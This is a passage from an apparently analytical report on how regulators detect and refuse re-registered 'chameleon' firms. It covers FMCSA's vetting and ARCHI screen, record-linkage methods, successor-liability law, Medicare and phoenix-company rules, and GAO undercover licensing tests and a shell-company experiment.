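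GAO published the results for August 2008 to May 2011:

| | Bus companies | Household movers |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted | 2,775 | 3,002 |
| Approved | 2,075 (75%) | 1,173 (39%) |
| Rejected | 657 (24%) | 751 (25%) |
| Withdrew | 43 (2%) | 551 (18%) |
| Switched to a freight application | Not applicable | 527 (18%) |

The quarter of applicants that FMCSA rejected included firms that failed to answer its letters and firms whose own safety records were bad enough to justify rejection. The published figures don't separate these firms from suspected chameleons, so they don't show what share of applicants were evaders.

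More than a third of the movers who applied withdrew or switched to a freight application, and FMCSA did not vet freight applicants at the time. Officials believed that some did this to avoid the vetting, but could not be certain. If they were right, the screen deterred some evaders from applying as movers but still let them enter as freight carriers.

GAO estimated that FMCSA could close that gap with two to three more specialists, since reviewing only the freight carriers that GAO's method flagged would add about 74 reviews a month. FMCSA agreed with the idea but thought it would need more staff than that.

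### ARCHI

FMCSA then built an automated screen very close to GAO's design. According to FMCSA's 2013 report, the prototype was ready that March. Its name was ARCHI, for Application Review and Chameleon Investigation, and it worked in four steps:

1. An existing search tool looks for earlier carriers that resemble the applicant.
2. ARCHI gives each one a match score, using GAO's formula.
3. It searches crash, fine and safety-rating databases for any of GAO's six motives.
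4. It colour-codes applications that have at least one match with both a high enough score and a motive, so that the specialists can look at them.

The formula was weaker on live applications than on old data. The application form did not require a Dun & Bradstreet number, and new firms often have none, so one of the three fields worth 2 points would be blank for many applicants. GAO could use the number because it was studying carriers that had already been in business for a while.

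FMCSA loaded 3,742 applications from 2013 into ARCHI, along with chameleons its specialists had already caught. It reported that the tool was "generally" successful but gave no figures. Those known cases could have provided a first estimate of recall, although an inflated one, because the specialists had used computer matches to find them. FMCSA planned to measure false positives and false negatives at different thresholds by September 2014.

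GAO closed its recommendations as implemented because FMCSA had extended the screening to all applicants in February 2016 and started to evaluate it, according to GAO's follow-up page. The page gives no evaluation results. The only overall numbers come from the trade press. FreightWaves' *Has FMCSA's Decade-Old Chameleon Carrier System Been Running on Autopilot?*, which is highly critical of FMCSA, reports that ARCHI had screened nearly 90,000 applicants and flagged about 8,000 by 2016.

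That is about 9% of applicants, or five times the rate at which GAO's method flagged them. Looser matching might explain the gap, since FMCSA had been working on software that accepts near-matches as well as exact ones. The extra flags could then include evaders that GAO missed, or many honest firms. Only the outcomes of the applications could show which, and according to FreightWaves, FMCSA has consistently declined to say how many flagged applicants it refused.

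FreightWaves also describes a failure to use information that investigators had already recorded. In 2016 they found that a Michigan operator had run at least four trucking companies, three of which FMCSA had put out of service. In their review of one of these companies, they predicted that it would come back as Specialized Solutions LLC, and it did. The new company received its operating authority anyway. The owner later admitted changing names to hide his safety record from customers. A simple name search would have been enough to catch the new company if anyone had connected the review to the application.

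### The 2025 memo and the new registration system

More recently, the Department of Transportation, FMCSA's parent department, told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that since January 2025 FMCSA has investigated about 1,400 applications that showed signs of reincarnation and denied operating authority to more than 600 of the firms, or about 43%.

If every denied firm was an evader, the screen's precision among cases that reached an investigator is 43%. It may be lower, because firms can be denied a license for other reasons, such as not replying. According to the letter, about 94,000 applicants a year are subject to screening. At the 2016 rate, ARCHI would generate more than 8,000 flags for them, but investigators apparently see only a small fraction of that number. Either the screen now flags far fewer firms, or most flags never lead to an investigation.

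FreightWaves' *DOT Memo Reveals New Crackdown on Chameleon Carriers* describes an apparently new approach that a DOT official proposed in a November 2025 memo. Every carrier would get a "severity" score based on suspicious patterns, including shared addresses, rapid turnover of registration numbers, clusters of near-identical companies, and leased trucks that move from one new company to the next. The leaked draft did not commit the department to anything.

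It also did not mention ARCHI, and FreightWaves asked whether the department had forgotten that it already owned such a system. *Chameleon Carriers, Fraud Detection, and FMCSA's Evolving Data Strategy* (Carpenter, 2025) states that ARCHI is still in use but cites no source. Carpenter also wrote the FreightWaves article that asked whether ARCHI was running.

The two ideas overlap, but under the memo's version a carrier whose trucks move between registrations looks suspicious even if nobody has recorded a violation. That partly answers FMCSA's objection to the motive criterion. The memo's version is likely to raise more false alarms, though, since small honest carriers often share yards, lease each other's trucks and employ relatives.

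FMCSA has replaced its registration system with Motus, which opened to carriers in May 2026. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* traces the plan for a single online system back to August 1996. Applicants must upload a government identity document and scan their face, according to Benesch's *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026).

This should stop people from applying under an invented or stolen name, though not from using a willing nominee.

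DOT's letter describes two further changes that bear more directly on re-registered firms. Motus is to automatically screen every application for new, additional or reinstated authority. Later, FMCSA is to extend its business checks to updates of existing registrations, which would raise the number of applicants it screens from about 94,000 to 480,000 a year. Without checks on updates, an owner could avoid screening by taking over a dormant carrier with a clean record and changing its details instead of filing a new application.

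Land Line's *FMCSA launches Motus; carriers run into early snags* reports that on 19 May carriers could not claim their registration numbers in Motus, and so could not update anything. In September FMCSA was still stabilising the system, and it paused enforcement of the updates that carriers must file every two years, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026). These problems can leave outdated phone numbers and addresses on file, which makes matching less reliable. The proposed REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary inactivate some registration numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

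CarrierOK, a private company, claimed that FMCSA's data showed a large effect from the identity checks, then issued a correction after Overdrive asked about its method. It had compared the number of applications filed with the number published, but the identity check takes place before filing, so people who fail it never appear in the data. Overdrive's *FMCSA's facial recognition tech actually stopping fraudsters?* found that the checks had not halved the number of new authorities, though FMCSA says they have had some effect. A cloud provider that keeps no record of abandoned sign-ups would also miss the people its checks stopped.

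### Other ways to match

GAO's weights are partly guesswork. An employer-number match is about 43,000 times rarer than an address match, yet it is worth only four times as many points. Statisticians have a more principled method, probabilistic record linkage, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised in 1969. It needs two numbers for each field:

- m, the chance that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same business
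- u, the chance that it agrees when they don't

Agreement on the field multiplies the odds that the two records refer to the same entity by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

In an invented example, the odds that a given pair of carriers is a predecessor and its successor are 1 to 100 million before any comparison. Half of all re-registered firms keep their address, and one unrelated pair in 100,000 shares one. A matching address therefore multiplies the odds by 50,000, but they are still only 1 to 2,000. In the same example, 1% of re-registered firms keep their employer number, and one unrelated pair in 100 billion shares one by mistake. A matching employer number alone multiplies the original odds by a billion, making them 10 to 1 in favour.

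The method also lowers the odds of a match when details differ. A different address halves the odds, but a different employer number barely lowers them, multiplying them by 0.99, which is right if nearly every evader gets a new number. Record linkage can also give partial credit for similar spellings, and more credit for sharing a rare surname than a common one.

Estimating m is the hard part, because it requires a set of known predecessor-successor pairs. FMCSA's denied applications could supply one, but they over-represent careless owners, who are more likely to get caught. The simple version also treats fields as independent. Two honest firms in the same office may share both a switchboard and an address, and multiplying the factors for those two fields would greatly overstate the evidence that one firm is the other's successor.

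GAO's formula and record linkage compare companies two at a time. Network matching instead maps companies, people, addresses, phones and vehicles as points, with a line between any two that a record connects. An investigator can then look for sanctioned firms within a few steps of an applicant, even firms that share nothing directly with it.

A network would help with owners who change identity repeatedly, because it would keep the whole chain of companies. One North Carolina company in GAO's 2009 report had replaced a carrier that FMCSA shut down in 2003, and was then succeeded by another company. GAO's 2012 method kept only the strongest match for each applicant, so it would have discarded part of that history. A network could also connect the California company that scored zero to its predecessor through five drivers and six vehicles, once inspectors had recorded them.

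Network matching is less reliable when many unrelated firms share a connection. A large truck yard, or an agent who files papers for hundreds of carriers, puts thousands of firms within two steps of each other. The software has to give such connections less weight, much as GAO discounted addresses, and an evader who knows this can make a match less likely by registering at an address that many other firms use.

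Even a correct link can have an innocent explanation. In another of GAO's California cases, the owner of a bus company that FMCSA had shut down said she had sold it to one of her drivers. He was the registered owner of a new company with the same phone and fax numbers, and she was working as his assistant. Any of these methods could connect the two companies, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the sale was real.

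## Proving that two firms are the same and refusing the second

Even a high-scoring match between an applicant and a sanctioned firm is only a reason to investigate. Before a regulator can hold the sanctioned firm's record against the applicant, it usually has to show that the two are legally the same business. To do this, it relies on successor liability, a doctrine courts developed to decide when a company that takes over another's business also takes over its debts.

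The starting point favours the new company. In most American states, a company that buys another's assets does not take on the seller's debts, as GAO explained in 2012. Few people would buy trucks from a failing haulier if its unpaid fines came with them. Most states recognise four exceptions:

1. The buyer agreed, explicitly or by implication, to take on the debts.
2. The deal amounted to a merger.
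3. The new company is a "mere continuation" of the old one.
4. The parties made the deal fraudulently, to escape liability.

FMCSA typically relied on mere continuation when it pursued chameleon carriers.

### Same owners or same business

In most states, mere continuation depends on whether the two companies have the same officers, directors and shareholders. An owner can defeat this strict test by putting the new company in a relative's name. FMCSA had this problem in Florida, where a suspect could name a spouse as the new company's officer.

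Federal courts developed a looser test called substantial continuity. Its eight factors are whether the new company kept the old one's employees, supervisors, premises, products, name, assets and general operations, and whether it presents itself to the public as the same business. FMCSA officials told GAO that they weighed the factors equally and did not need all eight. A few states, including Michigan, use a similar list alongside the traditional exceptions.

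The eight factors overlap a lot. A stranger who buys a bus company at a fair price will probably keep its drivers, depot, buses and routes, and perhaps its name, and so would meet most of the factors despite having nothing to hide. The looser test catches the owner who hides behind a daughter, but it can also catch an honest buyer unless the regulator looks at why the new company exists.

The regulator's case is even harder to prove in some states. In New York, FMCSA could struggle if the two carriers had operated at the same time, even briefly. Under a Texas statute, the new company takes on only the debts it expressly agrees to, and FMCSA officials said cases there were difficult unless the carrier admitted being a chameleon.

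Here is how three invented cases would probably come out:

| New company | Mere continuation | Texas statute | Substantial continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same owner moves the buses and drivers to a new company | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
| The owner does the same, but in her daughter's name | Probably not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| A stranger buys the business at a fair price and runs it as before | Not liable | Not liable | Possibly liable |

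### The Williamson decisions

FMCSA used state law until 2006, when an administrative law judge (an official who hears cases within the department) ruled in a case against Williamson Transport that the federal test should apply. In January 2009, FMCSA's Assistant Administrator, who reviews such rulings, overturned the ruling and said state law was the right standard.

FMCSA's lawyers asked him to reconsider. In July 2010 he replied that he did not need to choose between the common law, state law and the federal test, because FMCSA had failed to prove its case under any of them. This left it unclear which test would apply in later cases, so FMCSA gathered enough evidence to satisfy both the federal test and whichever state test might apply.

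Officials in FMCSA's Southern Service Center said that several chameleon cases had taken three to six weeks before the 2010 decision, and that similar cases now took six to twelve months. The Midwestern and Eastern centres saw little change, because states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan already had tests close to the federal one. These are officials' estimates, and GAO did not compare case files. But the regional difference is consistent with legal uncertainty being the cause, since the extra work was greatest where the state and federal tests differed most.

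Proving that one company was the successor to another was harder in some states than in others, which also gave owners a reason to be selective about where they incorporated. FMCSA officials suspected that some carriers were choosing states on this basis, for instance New York instead of New Jersey.

The process was slow even without the uncertainty. FMCSA had to send the suspected successor a notice of claim, which the carrier could contest in several ways, including at a formal hearing. Cases usually took weeks but could take years. FMCSA said it had enough staff to pursue only cases with serious safety violations.

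### The reincarnated-carrier rule

FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) replaced this patchwork with one national standard and a faster procedure. To shut a carrier down under the rule, FMCSA must show two things.

The first is a link between the companies, either substantial continuity or affiliation through common ownership or control. The affiliation option covers sister companies, which OFAC's 50 percent rule does not.

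Second, someone must have used the new or affiliated company for the purpose of avoiding an order, a legal requirement, a fine, an enforcement action or a bad record.

The rule lists 13 factors that FMCSA may consider. Many resemble those on the older federal list, but useful additions include the price paid for the old firm's assets, the dates on which one company closed and the other opened, and whether the insurance policy carried over. A sale for a dollar the week after a shutdown order looks much more like evasion than a sale at market price a year before one. FMCSA decides on "the greater weight of the evidence", meaning that evasion must be more likely than not.

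Groups that commented on the draft disagreed about the purpose requirement. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, wanted FMCSA to look only at results, because intent is hard to prove. The American Trucking Associations wanted intent to count more than any other factor. An explosives industry association pointed out that some of its members run several commonly owned fleets and might meet all of the last 11 factors without intending to evade anything.

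FMCSA kept purpose in the test but gave it no fixed weight. A carrier cannot escape just by asserting a business reason, since FMCSA checks that reason against the other evidence. This seems like the right compromise, because without a purpose requirement the test would count against the explosives companies. If FMCSA needed direct proof of intent, it would rarely win.

That summer, Congress supported the rule with a highway law known as MAP-21, which prohibited carriers from using common ownership, management, control or family relationships to conceal a history of violations (Todd and Rice, 2026, *Chameleon Carriers*). Including family relationships makes it harder for an owner to hide behind a spouse or daughter. In 2014, FMCSA's *Patterns of Safety Violations by Motor Carrier Management* extended the agency's powers to the people who run carriers. FMCSA can suspend or revoke the operating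 authority of a for-hire carrier that lets someone with an egregious safety record exercise controlling influence over it.

In 2013, FMCSA applied the 2012 rule to four trucking companies in Olathe, Kansas. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, investigators found that the companies shared vehicles, drivers and management, and that two of them existed to avoid an order shutting down a third, Nationwide, over unpaid fines. That order dated from July 2008, so the owners had evaded it for years.

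The Kansas case shows that the transport lawyers Todd and Rice exaggerate when they describe enforcement of the prohibition up to 2026 as "essentially nonexistent". But even FMCSA expected the rule to put fewer than 50 carriers a year out of service.

### Medicare asks about associates

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Under a 2019 enrolment rule, CMS can refuse a clinic or equipment supplier because of who its owners have associated with, without proving that the applicant is a successor to another firm.

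The rule concerns affiliations with other health providers. An affiliation can be a stake of 5% or more, a partnership, a post as officer or director, day-to-day managerial control, or an arrangement under which one provider assigns its Medicare payments to another. When CMS asks, an applicant has to disclose any affiliation from the past five years with a provider that has one of four marks against it:

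- an uncollected debt to Medicare, Medicaid or the children's health insurance programme
- a payment suspension
- an exclusion from federal health programmes
- a denied, revoked or terminated enrolment

The five-year limit applies to the affiliation. The suspension, exclusion or revocation itself can be older.

CMS then decides whether the affiliation poses an "undue risk" of fraud, waste or abuse. It considers how long the affiliation lasted, how close it was, whether and why it ended, what the other provider did, and whether the affiliation existed when the provider did it. A doctor who held 5% of a clinic and sold the stake four years before the clinic got into trouble should be judged a much lower risk than the clinic's former manager.

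CMS can also refuse applicants for failing to disclose an affiliation they knew or should have known about. Todd and Rice note that American truckers applying for operating authority must similarly disclose ownership, control and family links with other carriers, and that FMCSA can withhold or revoke authority if they do not. Proving that an applicant left a name off a form is often much easier than proving that two companies are the same business.

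CMS introduced the Medicare disclosure duty in phases. In the first phase, an applicant has to disclose affiliations only if CMS has already concluded that the applicant probably has a relevant one and asks about it. The 2019 rule left any requirement that all applicants disclose to later rulemaking. So the disclosure can confirm a suspicion and fill in details, but it will not reveal a link that CMS did not already suspect.

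The same rule also targets re-registered firms more directly. CMS can refuse a provider whose enrollment it previously revoked under another name or business identity, and it can bar a revoked provider from re-enrolling for up to ten years, or twenty after a second revocation.

### Phoenix-company law

British and Australian law approaches the problem through insolvency. The typical phoenix company takes over a failed company's assets but not its debts.

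In Britain, section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986 bars directors of a company that goes into insolvent liquidation from helping to run another business with the same or a confusingly similar name for five years, unless a court agrees or an exception applies. The ban covers anyone who was a director in the 12 months before the liquidation. Breaking it is a crime and can make the director personally liable for the new company's debts.

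A name ban works against owners who want to keep the old firm's reputation but does little against those who want to lose it. Iguala BusMex had a new name, and Angel Tours had not gone into liquidation, so a rule like section 216 would not have applied to either company.

Courts can also disqualify a British director from running any company, whatever its name, for 2 to 15 years. This is closer to what a licensing regulator needs, but a disqualified director can still evade the ban by using a nominee.

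Australia has focused more on the assets. A 2020 law made it an offence to transfer a company's property for less than its market value, or less than the best price reasonably obtainable, when this keeps the property from creditors. Liquidators can recover the property. The law also stops directors from escaping responsibility by backdating their resignations. Separately, Australia's company regulator can disqualify someone for up to five years if they were an officer of at least two failed companies within seven years and liquidators have reported on those failures. The regulator doesn't have to show that one company succeeded another.

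Evidence about the size of the phoenix problem is much better than evidence about the effect of these laws. The consultancy PwC estimated in 2018 that potential illegal phoenix activity cost Australia A$2.85 billion to A$5.13 billion a year. The estimate predates the 2020 law and did not measure how much evasion any disqualification prevented.

### Why refusal matters more than a later fine

The approaches differ in what the authority has to prove and in who bears the cost of delay.

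| | What the authority has to show | When it takes effect | Challenge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMCSA, notice of claim | The successor test of the state, and perhaps the federal one | Weeks to years | Several routes, including a hearing | Old fines, merged record or shutdown |
| FMCSA, 2012 rule | A link and a purpose to evade, on the greater weight of the evidence | Day 21, if the carrier does not contest it | Petition within 15 days, which normally suspends the order | Shutdown, merged record or both |
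| Medicare, 2019 rule | Undue risk from an affiliation | An applicant cannot bill until CMS enrols it | Reconsideration, then a judge, an appeals board and the courts | Refusal or revocation |
| UK name ban | A prohibited name and a role in the failed company | No prior decision needed | Criminal or civil trial | Prison, fine or personal liability |

In 2012 the fine for a first evasion was $200 to $500, which could be less than the $300 fee for applying for operating authority. FMCSA wanted Congress to raise the fine to between $2,000 and $5,000. That would barely have changed the incentive for the Texas coach company that owed $143,000. With a $5,000 fine, FMCSA would have to catch about 97% of owners in that position before paying the debt cost less, on average, than evading it, compared with 99.7% at $500.

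Higher fines for ordinary safety violations can also backfire because, as GAO pointed out, they give owners a stronger reason to become chameleons. The penalty for evasion therefore has to rise faster than the penalties owners are trying to evade.

Carriers that defy a shutdown order now face fines of up to $29,980 a day, according to Todd and Rice. Five days at that rate would exceed the Texas company's old fine. But the daily penalty starts only when the order takes effect, so an owner can run the new company until then, close it and open a third. FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* describes carriers that appear to treat their registration numbers as disposable. In one network, inspectors found the same Ford pickup operating under seven carriers' numbers in 12 states.

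Suppose a re-registered firm earns $10,000 a month in profit, and FMCSA takes nine months to prove that it is the same firm as before. By then the owner has made $90,000 and owes perhaps $500 for the evasion. FMCSA can also demand the old fine, but can collect it only if there is still a company with money to pay it. If FMCSA had refused the application, the owner would have made nothing and the firm's trucks would not have been on the road for those nine months.

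The power to refuse a licence also gives applicants a good reason to answer questions quickly and produce documents, because delay hurts an applicant but helps a carrier that is already running. A for-hire carrier must show that it is willing and able to follow the safety rules, so FMCSA does not start with the whole burden of proof.

A regulator can probably stop many more firms by vetting applicants than by shutting down firms already operating. FMCSA rejected 1,408 bus and moving companies in the first 33 months of its vetting programme, or about 510 a year. That is at least ten times the number of carriers it expected to shut down each year under the 2012 rule, even though the vetting covered only about 2% of applicants. The comparison is rough because many of the rejected firms were not chameleons.

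FMCSA did not have this power over freight carriers in 2012. They received a provisional registration when they applied, often months before their first safety audit. The audit included six yes/no questions about links to other carriers, but FMCSA could not refuse or cancel a registration merely because the answers looked suspicious.

### When the suspicion is wrong

Some honest reasons for setting up a new company leave the same traces as evasion. When the owner of a trucking company dies, his daughter may take over the trucks, the drivers and the phone number. After a divorce, one spouse may take half the fleet and start again from the same yard. A regulator can usually check these explanations against a death certificate, a court order or a bank record of the purchase price, all of which are hard to fake. The dates also show whether the change came before or after the trouble with the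 regulator.

Investigators need to know what to do with the answers. GAO found that FMCSA gave its auditors little guidance on their six questions. Pennsylvania officials worried that an auditor could flag a carrier for leasing vehicles from another, which is often an ordinary transaction. Florida officers thought asking about affiliations was of little use, because company officers have legitimate professional ties to officers at other companies.

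How sure a regulator should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that the applicant is an evader, H the harm from admitting an evader and C the harm from refusing an honest firm. Refusing does less harm on average when qH is greater than (1 − q)C, or

q > C / (C + H)

If refusing an honest firm is as bad as admitting an evader, the regulator should refuse when evasion is more likely than not, which is the standard in FMCSA's 2012 rule. If admitting an evader is nine times as bad, the regulator should refuse when the probability of evasion is above 10%. This supports a looser standard, such as Medicare's "undue risk", where the stakes are high. But at a 10% threshold the regulator could refuse nine honest firms for each evader, and telling those firms that the policy works on average is not enough.

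The objection to guilt by association is strongest here, because a refused applicant may have broken no rule and may have been refused for the conduct of a former partner, a parent company or a minority investor. People who have worked in a small industry for years are likely to know somebody with a bad record. A strict policy could also discourage experienced people from leaving a bad firm to start a better one.

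The usual reply is that a link between two firms only justifies a closer look, and that a fair procedure can correct mistakes. The applicant should learn which firm the regulator has linked it to and why, have a chance to explain, and get a prompt decision from someone who did not make the original finding.

FMCSA's 2012 rule requires an order to state its factual and legal basis. A carrier has 15 days to ask for a review and 30 days from the order to send its evidence. FMCSA's enforcement staff then have 15 days to respond, and the Assistant Administrator has 30 more to decide. The process takes at most 75 days, unless FMCSA asks to enforce the order in the meantime, which pauses the count while the Assistant Administrator considers the request.

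Under this timetable, the order normally has no effect during the review. This protects honest carriers well, but it also gives a dishonest carrier up to 54 more days on the road than it would have had without a petition. At the application stage, an honest applicant instead loses business every day of the appeal. A conditional licence, with a limited fleet and early inspections, could reduce that loss where the evidence is weak.

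Rejected applicants do appeal. On 9 March 2026, FMCSA posted at least three orders dismissing such appeals. In September, its *Adjudication Decisions* listed more of them, along with a final order on two companies' challenge to a shutdown and a merged record. But small carriers may struggle to use these rights well. FMCSA acknowledged in 2012 that most small businesses represent themselves in its enforcement proceedings.

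Congress is now considering powers to shut down carriers faster. *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) compares two bills, SAFE and REVOKE, that take different approaches to repeat offenders. REVOKE would allow immediate inactivation, which could remove the extra weeks an evader gains by contesting an order. But an honest carrier would also be off the road before anyone had heard its explanation, so appeals would need to be faster too.

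## What undercover applications and field experiments found

FMCSA can count the firms it refuses but not the evaders it lets through. Investigators who invent the applicants know which ones the screen should reject, so they can measure its recall on the kind of sham firm they send. To estimate false alarms, they also have to send applicants that should pass.

GAO has tested American regulators using a few sham firms at a time and no honest-looking ones for comparison. Three political scientists and their colleagues have e-mailed thousands of company-formation agents and banks, posing as both risky and ordinary customers.

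### Sham firms and nuclear licences

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American companies that use radioactive materials, for example in hospitals or on building sites. It has handed this job to the state government in most states, which it calls "agreement states". It sorts materials into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous.

In 2003 GAO warned that terrorists could exploit the licensing system. The NRC responded in late 2006 with guidance listing 12 checks, such as looking the applicant up online, but examiners could skip them if they saw nothing suspicious.

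Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, describe how GAO tested the licensing system with two invented companies. One applied to the NRC, which asked for some corrections to the form and mailed the licence about four weeks after the application. The examiner had asked the company to promise to bring its machines back to its office between jobs. The company, which had no office, made the promise, and the examiner accepted it.

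The other company applied to an agreement state. The examiner there said she would visit before granting a licence, so the investigators withdrew the application. Regulators in that state had long visited every new applicant, while visits were optional under the NRC's guidance. According to Kutz and colleagues, even a web search or a few calls to local offices would have raised serious doubts about the company that the NRC licensed.

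When GAO told the NRC what it had done, the NRC suspended this type of licensing and issued extra screening criteria within two weeks. It later required a visit to every applicant it did not already know and told examiners to stop presuming applicants were acting in good faith, according to Woodward's *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program* (2017).

GAO ran a second test in 2015 and published the results in *Nuclear Security* (2016). This time three invented companies applied for licences, one to the NRC and two to agreement states. Investigators rented empty premises for each company and did not try to make them look like a working business. The NRC and one state refused a licence after visiting, but the other state granted one.

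The officials who refused wanted to see safety equipment in place, asked detailed questions that the investigators struggled to answer, and could not verify the company's references. Woodward says that the official who approved the third company accepted general assurances that it took safety seriously and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. All three regulators used essentially the same guidance. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that the state's own review found its official had not followed all of its procedures.

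The NRC itself did better in the second test, refusing the kind of applicant it had licensed in 2007. But one approval out of three is consistent with a true approval rate from about 1% to 91%, and GAO did not choose the offices at random. The test was also easy to pass, because a visitor who finds an empty room has good reason to be suspicious. An evader who bought some equipment would have been harder to catch.

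The NRC and the states retrained their staff after the second test. In 2019 the NRC clarified its guidance on who counts as an unknown applicant and added questions about security to the visits. GAO accepted this as enough to close its recommendation on visits.

### Sellers who trusted the paper

The licence is supposed to limit what a company can buy, so GAO also tested the sellers. In 2007 and 2015, its investigators altered the licence they had obtained and showed it to suppliers. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a third investigation, in which investigators used forged licences without applying to a regulator.

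| Published | What the regulators did | What sellers did when shown a false licence |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The NRC granted a licence; a state planned a visit and GAO withdrew | Two out of two agreed to sell |
| 2016 | One state granted a licence; the NRC and another state refused | One out of one agreed to sell |
| 2022 | GAO did not apply for a licence | Two out of three sold |

Five of the six sellers accepted a false licence. In the 2022 investigation, the two American sellers shipped the material, and GAO refused it on delivery and sent it back. The sixth seller, a foreign company, asked the state regulator about the licence. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI. GAO points out that no American rule required this seller to check, and that checking was against its financial interest.

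The other sellers may not have broken any rules. A seller must confirm the licence with the regulator or through an NRC database for the two most dangerous categories, but can rely on a copy of the licence for category 3, which GAO was buying. One supplier said in 2007 that his company checked whether an order was within the limit printed on the licence but did not ask the NRC whether the terms were genuine, so both documents it compared came from the buyer.

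The sellers also could not see each other's orders. In the 2015 test, two suppliers were each ready to provide a category 3 amount, but the two orders together made a category 2 amount, which is more dangerous. The NRC's national tracking system did not cover category 3, so it would not have added them up. Chip sellers face a similar problem if a buyer splits a large order among several of them.

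GAO has asked the NRC since 2016 to make sellers confirm category 3 licences. The NRC drafted a rule, but its commissioners tied 2–2 on it in March 2024, and nothing more had happened by March 2026, according to GAO's follow-up to *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). The NRC has also postponed its work on making licences harder to forge and now expects to finish it in early 2027.

The NRC and GAO disagree about how much harm a mistake would do. NRC officials told GAO that a dirty bomb made with category 3 material would not be serious enough to justify an emergency order. The NRC counts only prompt deaths and immediate effects of radiation, whereas GAO includes the consequences of evacuation and contamination, which it expects to cause hundreds of deaths and cost billions of dollars. A phone call to the regulator is little trouble for an honest buyer, so it seems worth requiring even if the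 true harm is well below GAO's estimate.

### Medicare's long but shallow check

In 2007 and 2008, GAO tested Medicare with two invented medical equipment suppliers, one in Maryland and one in Virginia, that had no customers or stock. GAO's *Medicare* (2008) reports that CMS approved both.

A CMS contractor screened the companies against 25 standards and sent an inspector to both offices. CMS initially rejected them because they had not shown that they could fill orders or repair equipment. The companies then sent in a repair policy and resubmitted the same fake supply contracts, and CMS accepted both companies. The Maryland application took about nine months and the Virginia one about six.

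The contractor required a lot of paperwork, at one point asking for the full copy of an insurance policy of more than 100 pages, but it never established whether the Maryland company's wholesaler existed. It tried to reach the wholesaler through contact details the applicant had provided, received a vague answer and did not follow up. CMS had agreed after a 2005 GAO report to have its contractor inspect such wholesalers.

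The Virginia company then completed Medicare's trial billing process. CMS rejected its first few attempts, but the agency's help desk explained what was missing. GAO thought a real criminal in the same position could have billed for millions of dollars.

CMS said it was already tightening its requirements. New suppliers needed accreditation from an outside body, and CMS had proposed requiring most suppliers to open at least 30 hours a week and barring suppliers from sharing an office. These changes would make a sham supplier more expensive to run but would not reveal who was behind it.

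Random visits to firms already in the programme can estimate how many are shams, whereas an undercover application tests how easily one can get in. In December 2006 the health department's inspector general made random visits to 1,581 equipment suppliers in South Florida and found that almost a third had no office at the address they had given Medicare. This suggests that many real suppliers were shams like the ones GAO had invented.

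### E-mails to company-formation agents

GAO's tests are too small to produce useful percentages. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports a much larger experiment on formation agents, the businesses that set up companies for other people. Shell companies, which have no real business of their own, usually have a lawful purpose, but one with an untraceable owner is useful for laundering money or evading sanctions. International standards therefore require that the authorities be able to find the beneficial owner, which in practice depends on the formation agent asking for proof of identity.

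Around 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 requests to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each e-mail asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the request:

- The ordinary version came from a consultant in a low-risk country who wanted to limit tax and legal liability and keep his affairs confidential.
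- The corruption version came from a consultant who worked in government procurement and lived in a country known for corruption.
- Another version suggested a link to terrorist financing.
- Some versions mentioned the identification rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered extra money to ignore the rules.

Random assignment means agents who received a risky request should be similar on average to those who received an ordinary one. If the two groups respond differently, the customer's profile is probably the reason.

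Of the agents who replied, 22% asked for no identity documents and another 26% asked for less than the international rules require, so 48% failed to ask for proper identification. One agent told a customer with the terrorist-financing profile that it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

Nearly half of the agents on the list were American because the researchers ran a separate experiment on 1,722 American agents, so the 48% figure is not an average across countries. The researchers found the agents through Google searches, which do not produce a random sample, although a real customer might well look for an agent the same way.

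The researchers summarised the results with a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. This is a useful way to think about screening, because an evader needs only one careless seller. If 22% of replies ask for no documents and the replies are independent, the chance of finding at least one such agent among n replies is

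1 − (1 − 0.22)ⁿ

This comes to 71% after five replies and 92% after ten, so careful sellers provide little protection against an evader who can try many sellers.

### The effect of a risky profile

Agents were less likely to reply to the corruption profile than to the ordinary one, and those who did reply were less likely to ask for certified identity documents. The terrorist-financing profile received fewer replies and fewer offers of anonymous companies, but agents also asked it for documents less often.

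Part of the reason agents seemed to demand less from more suspicious customers may be that careful agents did not reply to them. Suppose 50 of 100 agents always ask for proper documents and 50 never do. If all of them reply to an ordinary customer, 50% of the agents who reply ask for documents. If half of the careful agents ignore a risky customer, only 25 of the 75 agents who reply ask for documents, or 33%, even though no agent has lowered its standards.

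Any comparison of only the agents who replied has this weakness. The researchers assigned the e-mails randomly, but the agents decided whether to answer, so the two groups of repliers may no longer be comparable. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) think that only a minority of cases involved agents using silence to screen out risky customers, because agents explicitly refused risky customers about as often as ordinary ones. This evidence is limited, since an agent who stays silent has no need to refuse. Even if some agents ignore him, the risky customer in this example still has 50 careless agents to choose from.

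Mentioning the rules did not make agents more likely to follow them, even when the e-mail also mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made agents much less likely to ask for certified documents. Regulators probably can't learn much from the first result about the effect of their own warnings, because a customer who quotes the law in an e-mail is not threatening an inspection.

### Why tax havens did better than rich countries

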